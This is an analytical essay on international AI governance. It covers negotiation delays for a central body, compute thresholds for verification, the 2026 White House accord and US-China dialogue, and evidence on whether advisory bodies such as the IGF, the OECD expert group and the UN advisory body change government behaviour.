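Cihon and colleagues studied cases in which governments had put other subjects under one central body, and found that progress was often slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The trade round that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months to reach a 38% cut. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force.

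Negotiations over AI could easily be slower. Talks on a new technology tend to take longer when a few countries have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know much more than governments. Both are true of AI, and AI systems would change a great deal during 91 months of talks.

A central body also gives companies a single place to lobby. Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. However, they point out that having many separate bodies can also help powerful companies, which can afford to send people to every meeting while smaller groups cannot.

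They worry most about creating a body that governments can't easily change. The International Labour Organization, for example, struggled to reform its rulemaking in the 1990s. A weak AI organisation could survive for decades and block a better one, while a very public failure could discourage governments from trying again.

Leaving each subject to a separate body has drawbacks too. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, encouraged companies to switch to HFCs. These are potent greenhouse gases, but governments took decades to amend the treaty. No central environmental body had the authority to resolve the conflict between ozone and climate goals sooner. Separate AI bodies could create a similar conflict, for instance if one promoted open models to help poorer countries while another tried to restrict them for security reasons.

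Supporters of a central body can answer some of these objections by changing its design. Governments could give its rules expiry dates, so that each rule had to be renewed or replaced. They could also copy ICAO's voting rule, which lets the council update technical standards without a new treaty. Ho and colleagues also suggest working with faster expert bodies and letting a smaller group of countries deal with urgent risks first.

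These measures would help once a body existed, but governments would first have to negotiate its founding treaty. Cihon and colleagues thought a centralised body could do better than a patchwork of separate ones if it was well designed and had a manageable remit, but could do worse if it was badly designed. For the time being, they recommended watching whether the existing bodies learned to coordinate. Six years later, the UN has added a panel and a yearly dialogue, but neither can settle conflicts between those bodies.

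### Why AI is harder to inspect than uranium

Inspectors can weigh uranium and seal its container, and turning it into weapons material takes specialised equipment that is hard to hide at scale. AI is harder to monitor because a trained model is a set of files that someone can copy and send abroad, and the chips used to train it also run ordinary online services.

Supporters of inspections therefore want to count chips and data centres. Training a leading model still takes a huge amount of computing, and Ho and colleagues note that the chip and cloud industries are concentrated in a few countries. They suggest automated monitoring could check a large training run without revealing everything about it. This would partly address governments' fear that foreign inspectors would steal secrets.

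A bigger difficulty is that developers keep finding cheaper ways to train. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If a model needs an amount of computing *C* today, a developer could train an equally capable one after *t* years for about

*C* × 10^(−*t*/2).

If a treaty set its threshold at the amount of computing needed to train a given model today, a developer could match that model with 10% of the permitted computing after two years and 1% after four. Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but inspectors would then have to watch many more companies and universities. A computing limit is therefore more useful for controlling the most advanced models for a few years than for keeping a particular ability out of reach permanently.

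In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where these companies can rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The rule suggests that officials think computing power can be measured well enough to regulate. Because companies can rent it from abroad, inspectors visiting a data centre would also need the cloud company's records to find out who was using the machines and for what.

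Other weapons treaties are a mixed precedent. Ho and colleagues describe the negotiations over how to check for chemical weapons as difficult, and those for biological weapons as unsuccessful. The largest AI training runs look more like the chemical case because they need big industrial sites, but a small model that copies a large one's abilities looks more like the biological case, since a few people could use it with ordinary equipment.

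### Whether the leading countries would join

Governments usually have to choose between strict rules and wide membership. In the Paris climate agreement, they accepted weaker obligations partly so that the US president could join without a vote in the Senate. The United States later left anyway. Cihon and colleagues expect the same problem with AI, because the countries that lead in AI are among those most opposed to global security rules.

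Ho and colleagues suggest offering members access to advanced models or computing power. This could attract many countries, but the United States already has plenty of both, and China is building its own chips. Each of the two would also worry that the other was secretly cheating.

Another answer is to begin with a few willing countries, or to split the subject into smaller agreements. Countries might accept rules on reporting accidents even if they rejected rules on inspecting data centres. Small groups decide faster, but countries that had no part in writing the rules may be less willing to join later. A group without the United States or China would also leave out a large share of the most advanced AI development.

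The best evidence of what the leading countries would accept comes from what they did in the autumn of 2026.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six American technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Trump administration prefers "super intelligence", or SI, to "artificial intelligence". According to AP, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it.

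Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but nobody can enforce it in court. A company could fire its auditor or ignore a bad report without any legal penalty for breaching it. The accord also gives foreign governments no say.

The accord is still useful evidence about competition. The companies may have found it easier to accept outside auditors because their main American rivals did so on the same day, which fits the argument that developers will accept burdens if their competitors do too. Supporters of a binding body most want it to have the power to order a stop to profitable projects, but the accord doesn't test whether the companies would obey such an order. A voluntary agreement may even weaken the case for a law if politicians come to think the companies have dealt with the problem.

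### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue the same month, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. The two sides agreed to create an emergency line for AI incidents, and Bessent hoped they would later agree on protocols for shared risks such as out-of-control agents.

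Trump and Xi Jinping approved the alert channel at their summit in Washington a few days later. The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). When a journalist asked whether talks between the two countries would be enough to govern AI worldwide, China's foreign ministry spokesman welcomed the talks but said the UN should be the main channel, according to *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (Xinhua, 2026).

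Bessent gave more detail about the agenda on 10 November, saying he expected officials to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods would be a modest start, but any certification scheme would need them.

Presidents Xi and Trump discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination on safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The officials' next session was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site United Daily News in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether that session took place.

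The main reported result of the Shenzhen meeting concerned military AI. Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, he described the agreement as a ban on launching a "major military operation" without a human. The second version is much narrower. If a general ordered an attack and AI-controlled drones then chose the targets, the operation would comply with the second version but probably not the first.

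VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. A written text might have settled which version the presidents meant. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the pledge would work.

Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them. The announcement was a change for Trump, who had long argued that regulation would help China catch up. But during the same trip he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He seems willing to make a deal with Xi but not to give an international organisation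 authority over American companies.

Other disputes between the two countries could also disrupt the dialogue. It is part of their trade consultations, and their current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Bessent leads the American side, and his department helped write the November chip restrictions, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. China objected to the restrictions three days before the presidents were due to meet, or soon after, and the meeting went ahead. But either government could suspend the AI talks to put pressure on the other over tariffs or chips.

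An alert channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, and the US and Chinese governments can run one without a new organisation. They would need to agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, and which officials would answer. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A short written agreement on how the channel would work would be better evidence of willingness than another general promise, though it would demand much less of them than letting inspectors into a data centre.

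## Does advice without power change what governments do?

An international body without binding powers can affect advanced AI mainly by persuading someone who has power, usually a government. Governments have adopted advisers' proposals many times, but most of these cases are weaker evidence of influence than they seem.

### A test in four steps

Advice has clearly changed what governments do if a proposal passes four steps:

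1. Advisers make the proposal in a document that other people can read.
2. Governments adopt it in a form the advisers would recognise.
3. Someone pays for it.
4. Officials, companies or other people then act differently.

Passing only the first two steps proves little. Adopting a text demands almost nothing of a government and can be a way to avoid doing something harder. Advisers also learn what governments will accept and may propose only that, in which case a high adoption rate partly reflects governments' influence on the advisers. Several people may also have had the same idea independently at about the same time.

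Spending is better evidence that advice has influenced a government, because money spent on one thing can't be spent on another. A change in conduct is better still, since that is the purpose of the advice.

The test will miss some influence. An official might learn at a forum that a planned law would break part of the network, and quietly drop the law. Some proposals, such as a ban or a definition, also need little money of their own. Even so, anyone who claims that a proposal had an effect should be able to name something that changed.

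### Twenty years of the IGF

Under paragraph 72 of the Tunis Agenda, the IGF's tasks include discussing public policy for the internet, connecting organisations that work on overlapping subjects, passing on good practice, and advising on how to make internet access cheaper and more available in developing countries. It can also identify new issues and, "where appropriate, make recommendations", but it has no oversight functions and adopts no resolutions. Each annual meeting produces a chair's summary and, since 2017, a set of short "messages" with the main points.

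The UN Secretary-General appoints a Multistakeholder Advisory Group of 40 people to plan the forum's programme, and replaces a third of them every year. Participants also work between meetings in "dynamic coalitions", self-organised groups on subjects such as child safety and access for people with disabilities. The forum had 32 of these coalitions in February 2026.

The Internet Governance Forum claims in its own account of its impact to have "shaped decisions taken throughout the world", but it gives no examples there. Its most visible effect is that people have set up similar forums. By February 2026 its secretariat recognised 178 national, regional and youth forums, and the organisers of each had to find money and volunteers. The Forum has therefore changed what people do, although the forums they set up are also places for discussion.

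Governments that changed their internet policy because of the IGF, the UN's main internet forum, are harder to find. Egypt hosted the annual meeting in November 2009 and cut off most of its internet access fourteen months later, during the protests against President Mubarak. When Ethiopia hosted the meeting in 2022, most people in its Tigray region had been without internet access for about two years. These are two striking cases out of twenty meetings, and nobody knows what either government would have done without the IGF, but they show that hosting the meeting commits a government to very little at home.

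*Why the IGF Now Sits at the Fault Line*, a CircleID essay, argues that the forum has a different kind of influence. Its staff and advisers set the agenda and decide how to summarise the discussion, and others then use the summaries as reference points. The essay predicts that this influence will grow now that the forum is permanent. That is plausible, but a good test would be whether governments cite the summaries when they make decisions.

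In its December 2025 resolution, the UN General Assembly asked UN bodies to take the outcomes of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) into account in their work, but didn't require them to reply. After twenty years, the forum's organisers were still looking for people who would use its work. Jennifer Chung, who chairs its advisory group, said in May 2026 that the outputs needed "very targeted landing spots", according to the transcript of ICANN's *Geopolitical, Legislative, and Regulatory Developments Update* (2026).

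### The plan for a stronger high-level body

UN officials had tried to solve this problem before. In 2018 Secretary-General António Guterres appointed a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation. In 2019 the panel set out three possible systems for governing digital technology. One, "IGF Plus", would add services such as a policy incubator and a help desk to the existing Internet Governance Forum.

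In his 2020 *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*, Guterres proposed a "strategic and empowered" high-level body for the IGF. It would deal with urgent issues, coordinate follow-up to the forum's discussions, and relay policy proposals to organisations that could make decisions. The body would try to move proposals from the first of the four steps to the second.

The plan met strong objections at a meeting in February 2021 with 226 participants. The Internet Governance Forum's *Open Consultation on the Proposed Multi-Stakeholder High-Level Body* (2021) describes three designs that members of the advisory group had worked out:

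- A separate body of about 25 people would have equal standing with the advisory group.
- A leadership team of five or six people would work inside the advisory group.
- A two-tier structure would put the high-level body in charge of strategy and leave the programme to the advisory group.

Supporters wanted someone to carry ideas from the forum to ministers and company executives. Opponents worried that a small group of prominent people would decide which discussions governments heard about, and so undermine an open forum. One participant pointed out that the Tunis Agenda already included most of the proposed functions, and thought the advisory group had become a programme committee partly because it lacked the resources to do more.

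An online questionnaire then drew 84 responses. According to the Internet Governance Forum's *Consultations on Paragraph 93(a) of the Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (2021), governments' views ranged from strong opposition to strong support. Only companies came close to a common position, which was to place the new body inside the advisory group. This was also the most popular option overall. Respondents generally accepted that the secretariat was already short of money and would need more staff to support the new body.

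The consultations ended without an agreed design. In 2022, Guterres created a Leadership Panel as a separate body, despite the preference for putting it inside the advisory group. The Panel has ten appointed members and five who serve because of another post they hold, including the advisory group's chair. Its official description repeats the 2020 proposal almost word for word.

The plan passed the second step on paper, but in practice the Panel seems to have a smaller role. The UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (DESA), which hosts the IGF's secretariat, held an expert meeting in New York in April 2026. The summary in UN DESA's *Internet Governance Forum Expert Group Meeting* (2026) recommends that the Panel concentrate on raising the forum's profile, attracting senior people and helping to find money. The experts also wanted clearer terms of reference so that the Panel wouldn't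 duplicate the advisory group's work, an overlap people had warned about five years earlier.

### Permanent status and partial funding

At the IGF's June 2025 meeting, members of the Leadership Panel asked for a permanent forum with sustainable funding, according to Digital Watch's *IGF Leadership Panel Event*. Six months later the UN General Assembly made the forum permanent. The Assembly had renewed the forum's mandate for five years in 2010 and for ten in 2015, so governments were already giving it longer mandates before the Panel members asked for permanence.

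Many others had asked for the same thing, and CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* reports broad support for it among governments. Governments found it harder to agree on the rest of the resolution. Afnic, which runs France's .fr domain, says an objection to the third revised draft reopened several dozen paragraphs. A fourth version also failed, and the Assembly's president had to step in before governments adopted the text by consensus.

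One dispute was over whether governments should have their own segment at the IGF. Some wanted more discussion among themselves, while others feared this would make the forum less open. They compromised on a dialogue among governments "with the participation of all stakeholders". The experts who met in April 2026 suggested adapting the ministerial sessions that host countries already organise, so this part of the resolution may change little.

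The case for permanence therefore passes the first two steps, although the Leadership Panel deserves only part of the credit. The third is less certain. The Secretary-General's funding proposal was due during the Assembly's eightieth session, which ended in September 2026. The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network, which works on cross-border internet law, had suggested that the resolution specify a mix of core UN money and voluntary contributions, but governments left the mix open.

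It is unclear whether the Secretary-General submitted a proposal before the session ended. The April meeting gives the best indication of what to expect. According to UN DESA, support from the UN's regular budget will probably be "partial", and other sources will still have to cover most of the costs of staff, premises and activities.

The IGF's budget is small. The United Nations' *Interim Statement of Income and Expenditure* (2026) shows that the IGF received $2.42 million in voluntary contributions in 2025 and spent $1.90 million, including $1.17 million on staff. It ended the year with $3.25 million available, enough for about twenty months at that rate of spending. Host governments pay most of the cost of the annual meetings separately.

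The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) has usually had less money than its plans required. BTW Media's *The IGF funding ledger and the shape of the programme* compares a planned budget of about $2.8 million a year for 2017 to 2025 with actual spending of about $810,000 in 2020 and $1.12 million in 2023. In 2025 more groups wanted support for work between meetings than the secretariat could afford, so the advisory group picked four. Money can affect which subjects people study even if nobody dictates a conclusion.

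The IGF also became permanent at a bad time for UN finances. The regular budget fell from about $3.72 billion in 2025 to $3.45 billion in 2026, and the UN abolished roughly 2,900 posts, according to CircleID's *The First Casualty*. But the IGF's total 2025 spending would be only about 0.05% of that budget, so if governments leave it dependent on donations, that will be partly because they have other priorities.

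ICANN has filled some of the gap. In May 2026 its board approved a one-time contribution of $1 million, more than half of what the IGF spent in the previous year. CADE's *ICANN commits US$1 million to support long-term future of Internet Governance Forum* lists the secretariat's administration and its work with developing countries among the uses. BTW Media notes that ICANN wanted an assurance that the money would pay only for the secretariat's operations, and asked that none of it support a proposed advocacy role that ICANN considered outside its own mission. These conditions are reasonable for a donor, but they show why a forum that discusses ICANN would be better off with a regular budget.

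It is too early to judge the fourth step. The forum's first meeting since it became permanent is due in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December 2026, and the organisers received official approval only in May. An ITU conference may be a better guide to what governments do. Member states were due to decide there in November whether to widen the remit of a working group on internet policy that only governments can join. ICANN's staff, who oppose the change, called the conference a "test case". If a government praised open internet governance in New York and then voted to widen the closed group's remit, it would have adopted the New York text without changing its behaviour.

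### The UN advisory body's seven recommendations

UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, with 39 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024. Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact three days later, so the experts' recommendations can be compared with what governments agreed to.

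| Recommendation | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An independent scientific panel on AI | The General Assembly created the UN Panel | Adopted |
| A policy dialogue twice a year | The Assembly created a yearly Global Dialogue | Adopted, but half as often |
| An exchange for AI standards, involving standards bodies, companies and civil society | Governments asked standards bodies to cooperate, and ITU and its partners set up a shared database | Weakened |
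| A network of centres offering training, computing power and data | The Assembly asked UN bodies to map existing programmes, fill gaps and set up a fellowship for officials | Weakened |
| A global fund for AI | Governments asked for a report on voluntary financing | Dropped so far |
| A global framework for AI training data | Governments set up a working group on data governance in general | Weakened |
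| An AI office in the UN Secretariat | The UN turned its technology envoy's office into the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies | Weakened, since AI is only one of its subjects |

Governments adopted two recommendations, weakened four and dropped one, though some of these classifications are debatable. The new UN office coordinates the Panel's secretariat, which is much of what the experts wanted an AI office to do, and a later Assembly could still create the fund.

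The overall pattern is clearer than the individual scores. Governments were most willing to create places for experts to report and officials to talk, and least willing to provide money. The Secretary-General's July 2025 report on financing discussed voluntary ways to fund a "minimum irreducible AI capacity" for every country, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. A year later, the fund was still a proposal. Even the request for a fellowship was controversial during the 2025 negotiations, because some governments thought it might duplicate existing programmes.

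The Advisory Body recommended the UN Panel, as Guterres notes in *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, but this doesn't show that the Panel exists because of the recommendation. Drafts of the Compact had included a scientific panel and a dialogue for months before the Advisory Body's final report came out. Its interim report of December 2023 could have influenced those drafts, since it had already called for regular scientific assessments of AI. But Ho and colleagues had described a similar commission in July 2023, before the Advisory Body existed, and the idea was already several years old.

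The Advisory Body may have contributed more by agreeing on proposals than by coming up with new ones. Its members came from many countries, including the United States and China, and a proposal they all supported was easier for diplomats to accept than one from a group of Western researchers.

The score also depends on what the Advisory Body chose not to ask for. It considered recommending an international AI agency with powers to monitor and enforce rules, but decided not to do so yet. Governments would almost certainly have refused, and the Advisory Body's record would have looked worse even if its arguments had been just as good.

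### How an OECD definition became law

The best evidence that advice can reach the fourth step comes from the OECD. In 2018 it set up a group of more than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society to draft principles for AI. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. OECD governments revised the draft and adopted it as a recommendation in May 2019, together with six other countries. An OECD recommendation has political weight but isn't legally binding.

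The principles that AI should be transparent, secure and fair are so broad that a government could claim to follow them without changing much. The definition of an AI system is easier to trace into law because legislators need exact wording.

| Text | How it defines an AI system |
|---|---|
| OECD, May 2019 | A machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set |
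| US National AI Initiative Act, January 2021 | Nearly the same words |
| European Commission's draft AI Act, April 2021 | Software made with certain listed techniques, whose outputs can include "content" |
| OECD revision, November 2023 | A machine-based system that infers how to generate outputs, including content, for explicit or implicit objectives |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Nearly the same words as the OECD revision |

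Congress already had a different, five-part definition of AI, which it had put into a defence law in 2018. Yet in the later act it used the OECD's main sentence and also copied the expert group's description of how an AI system works. In that description, the system perceives its environment, turns what it perceives into a model, and uses "model inference to formulate options for information or action". Congress is very unlikely to have come up with that phrase independently. President Trump's executive order on AI of January 2025 uses the same statutory definition, which had by then survived two changes of administration.

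The American act mostly organises federal research, so its definition doesn't place many duties on companies. The European AI Act's definition does, because most of the Act's obligations apply only to systems that meet it. In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines to help companies work out whether their software meets the definition. Regulators with public budgets apply the definition and companies have to make decisions because of it, so it passes all four steps.

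The experts of 2018 and 2019 can claim credit for the basic structure of the definition, but not for everything in the version that companies now have to follow. The Commission's 2021 draft already included "content" among a system's outputs, more than two years before the OECD added the word. OECD governments, many of them EU members, revised their definition while EU legislators were finishing the Act. By 2023, European law was influencing the OECD's text as well as being influenced by it.

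Even without the OECD's advice, the law would also have needed a definition of AI. The advice changed which borderline systems the rules covered and made it easier for companies to use the same terms in several countries, but it didn't cause Europe to regulate AI.

### The Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) began in December 2018 as a more ambitious proposal by Canada and France for an international panel on AI modelled on the IPCC. After some resistance from the United States, the plan became a partnership in which experts would also carry out practical projects. Fourteen countries and the European Union launched it in June 2020.

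Governments and experts shared control. A council of government representatives set the overall direction and decided who could join. A separate group of experts did the work, divided among four subjects: responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation. A steering committee with both government and non-government members connected the council and the experts. The OECD provided the secretariat, and centres in Montreal and Paris supported the experts, largely with money from their own governments.

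GPAI's experts could publish without asking the council to approve their conclusions, but their reports carried a notice that the views were not necessarily those of GPAI or its members. A government could pay for a report, send an official to its launch meeting, and still have no position on its recommendations.

GPAI's experts produced guidance on many subjects, including data trusts, using AI against climate change, and AI in the workplace. Few of these projects led to an easily identifiable law or budget. The most likely exception is a project on social media, which argued in 2023 that developers should have to provide a reliable way to detect a model's output before releasing the model. The final EU AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that machines can detect it.

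The GPAI report may have influenced the EU law, since its proposal is similar and EU legislators were still negotiating when it came out. But they could have arrived at the same rule without reading the report, because China had introduced rules requiring technical marks on AI-generated content in January 2023, and developers were already working on watermarks. The Act's wording doesn't show whether legislators used the report, because it contains no distinctive phrase from it comparable to the one that Congress copied from the OECD group.

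In July 2024 GPAI's members agreed to merge it with the OECD's work on AI. The OECD had run its own network of AI experts since 2020, on many of the same subjects and often for the same governments. A separate partnership also needed its own meetings and money, at a time when governments were starting new AI processes in the G7 and at the UN. The merged partnership kept GPAI's name and included 44 countries. Members that didn't belong to the OECD, such as India, had equal standing.

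### More bodies, or texts for later

These four records can be read as showing that advisory bodies mostly create more bodies. The High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation led to a roadmap, which led to the IGF's Leadership Panel. Another group of experts then discussed the Leadership Panel's future. The two recommendations from the UN's AI advisers that were adopted in recognisable form created another group of experts and another series of meetings. GPAI ended up joining an organisation that had been doing similar work throughout.

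Governments have good reasons to prefer forums that only advise. A new forum lets them respond to public concern without taking sides between companies and critics, or among themselves. It costs little and commits nobody to a rule. The officials and experts involved usually also want the work to continue. At each stage someone can point to progress, even if no developer or ministry has changed what it does.

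The other reading is that advisory bodies write texts that governments use when they are ready to act. The OECD definition is the best support for this reading. Congress and EU legislators needed a definition for their own purposes, and one that many governments had already accepted saved them from arguing over new wording. Another example is the IPCC-style panel that Canada and France proposed in 2018, which failed in its original form but left an idea the UN could draw on when it wanted a scientific body seven years later.

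Both readings can be true of the same body. Governments used the text that the UN's AI advisers wrote, but they used it to create more advisory bodies. The more important difference is what the recipients needed. Legislators who had already decided to pass a law took a definition because they needed one. Good drafting couldn't win support for the fund the UN advisers proposed, because governments hadn't decided to pay for anything.

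The OECD group had two other advantages. Government officials helped draft the text, so someone in each capital understood it and had a reason to defend it, and the OECD had a council that could adopt it. The IGF has neither advantage. Its participants don't negotiate a common text and no government has to take a position on what they discuss, so the IGF is easier to join but its discussions are harder to use in making policy.

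An advisory body on advanced AI that wanted to affect the law could learn from this and draft clauses that legislators will need, such as a definition of a serious incident or a standard format for test results. This would probably have more effect than calling on governments to cooperate. But the approach works better for changes that governments already want to make than for rules they are avoiding.

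### Telling influence from coincidence

Counting adopted proposals can't separate these explanations, because it leaves out what governments would have done anyway. Some invented figures show the difference that a comparison makes. Suppose that 40 countries helped to draft a new definition and 40 did not:

| | Used similar wording before | Used it five years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took part in drafting | 10 of 40 (25%) | 30 of 40 (75%) | 50 points |
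| Did not take part | 4 of 40 (10%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 20 points |

Taking part raised adoption by an estimated 30 percentage points, which is less than the organisers would suggest if they said that 75% of participants adopted their definition. 25% of participants already had something similar, so 50% changed, and 20% of the countries that stayed away moved in the same direction. Subtracting 20 from 50 gives the estimate of 30, which assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate. They may not have, because a country planning a law has more reason to join the drafting.

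Researchers could study the IGF in a similar way, because countries started their national forums in different years. They could measure how internet shutdowns or new internet laws changed after each forum began, and compare that with the change in similar countries that had no forum yet. A fall in shutdowns only after forums opened would be modest evidence that discussion matters, but a fall everywhere at once would more likely have another cause.

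This kind of comparison doesn't work for a single global decision, such as creating the UN Panel, because there is no second case to compare it with. Drafts of the negotiating text are more useful there. The case for influence is strong if a proposal first appears in the drafts shortly after an advisory report comes out and the diplomat who added it cites the report. Copied wording also helps, particularly an unusual phrase or a mistake that two writers would be unlikely to make independently.

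Negotiators could make the influence of advice much easier to trace by publishing dated drafts that show which delegation proposed each change. Advisory bodies could keep their own record of each recommendation, with the date, the governments that already supported it, and what happened to any funding involved. The experts who met in April 2026 asked the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) to develop measures of its impact. They suggested tracking its ability to bring people together and how much participants engage, but both could improve every year even if no government changed its policy.

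## Do non-governmental participants influence the final text?

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 outside organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. People disagree about what attendance achieves. Some think that companies, academics and civil society groups improve the texts that governments later agree on. Others think governments invite them mainly to make decisions taken elsewhere look more widely supported. Critics of corporate power add that open forums favour companies, which can afford to send people to every meeting.

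The Dialogue is a useful case because the participants stated their priorities in writing before the session and the co-chairs published a summary afterwards, so readers can compare the two.

### Who writes the Dialogue's texts

The UN General Assembly decided that the Dialogue should meet once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. The Assembly's president appoints two co-chairs for each session, one from a developing country and one from a developed country. The co-chairs choose the main topics and write the summary. In 2026 they were Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, their countries' ambassadors to the UN.

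Outside groups could answer a written consultation, join regional and online meetings, and sign up in advance to speak in Geneva. The UN explained before the session that a senior person from a company or civil society group could also apply to co-chair one of the four thematic discussions. These discussions were meant to help identify possible priority actions "for consideration in the Co-Chairs' summary", according to the session description published with the UN transcript. The Co-Chairs could therefore use a suggestion or leave it out.

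Because governments don't negotiate the summary, the co-chairs can include points that some governments dislike, but the text also has less political weight, as Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out.

The text from the second session, to be held in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will carry more weight than the earlier summary, and outside groups will have less control over it. The co-chairs must hold "intergovernmental consultations" to agree on common understandings about the priorities for international AI governance. They must take into account the earlier summary and contributions from other groups, but only governments will decide what is agreed. The UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* names the new co-chairs as Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea.

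The resolution doesn't specify whether governments should hold these consultations before or after the May session. If governments publish a draft by May, a company or charity could use the open session to object to a particular sentence. If they start drafting afterwards, outside groups will have to guess in May what the text might contain, and they will have no guaranteed chance to respond to it.

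The common understandings will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact. The resolution places this review in the Assembly's eighty-second session, and Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) gives the date as September 2027. (The briefing by Tanner and colleagues puts it in May, alongside the second session, which is too early.)

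At the review, the Assembly may also decide whether to continue the UN Panel and the Dialogue. Some participants in the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise understood the Dialogue's mandate to cover only one more session. Governments that find an open forum inconvenient could decline to renew it. The UN will have a new Secretary-General in 2027. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) notes that they can't abolish the Dialogue, because the Assembly created it, but could give it a lower priority.

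### What people asked for

*The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that civil society groups sent the largest share of the more than 1,500 written submissions, and that more than half of all submissions came from Asia and Africa. Companies therefore didn't dominate this stage by numbers, though a large company's submission may get more attention than a small charity's.

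The ranking may exaggerate the disagreement between governments, the only group to put capacity-building first, and the other groups, most of which put safety first. The submission by CCG and GNI (2026), a research centre in Delhi and a digital rights coalition, shows that the consultation form let people choose up to four of seven themes. A group's top priority was presumably the theme its members chose most often, so groups with different top priorities may still have chosen many of the same themes.

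Some invented figures show why this matters:

| | Chose capacity-building | Chose safety | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 governments | 45 (90%) | 43 (86%) | Capacity-building |
| 400 civil society groups | 312 (78%) | 320 (80%) | Safety |

In this example, a larger share of governments than of civil society groups chose safety, even though governments ranked it second. The real figures may differ considerably, but the ranking alone can't show how far apart the groups were. The UN could settle the question by publishing how many members of each group chose each theme.

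The written answers were more specific than the ranking. The Global South Alliance (GSA, 2026) wanted the Dialogue to define "AI red lines", meaning uses of AI too dangerous to human rights, democracy or society to accept. It also wanted governments to discuss how to implement moratoria on such systems. CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, wanted industry to take part "on equal footing with governments".

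### Which ranking the summary reflects

The co-chairs released their 18-page summary on 8 September 2026. According to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, they found four areas where views were starting to converge:

1. AI could do a lot for development, provided that countries weigh the risks and build capacity as well as access.
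2. Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so countries need investment and cooperation.
3. Everyone involved must consider human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and especially the protection of children.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to bring them together.

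Capacity-building is part of the first area and all of the second. Safety has no area of its own, although the first mentions risks and the third covers harm to children. The summary's main findings are therefore closer to the governments' ranking than to that of most other groups.

This doesn't show that the co-chairs ignored the other groups. They were listing points of agreement, and people who all consider safety urgent can still disagree about what to do. The co-chairs acknowledged in the summary that views differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance.

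The agenda also made this outcome more likely. The Assembly's resolution lists seven subjects, with safe and trustworthy AI first and capacity second. The co-chairs grouped them into four themes in a different order: opportunities, capacity, safety together with compatible regulation, and human rights. The areas of convergence keep much the same order, except that compatible regulation moved to the end and safety is no longer a separate subject.

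Aneja and Gupta object to putting opportunities and capacity ahead of safety and human rights. In their view, this treats wider access to AI as good in itself and leaves less room to ask who profits from it. But the co-chairs' emphasis had some basis in the same resolution, in which the Assembly said the discussions should help AI contribute to development and narrow digital divides. Governments had chosen that focus months before anyone responded to the consultation.

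### Red lines and human rights

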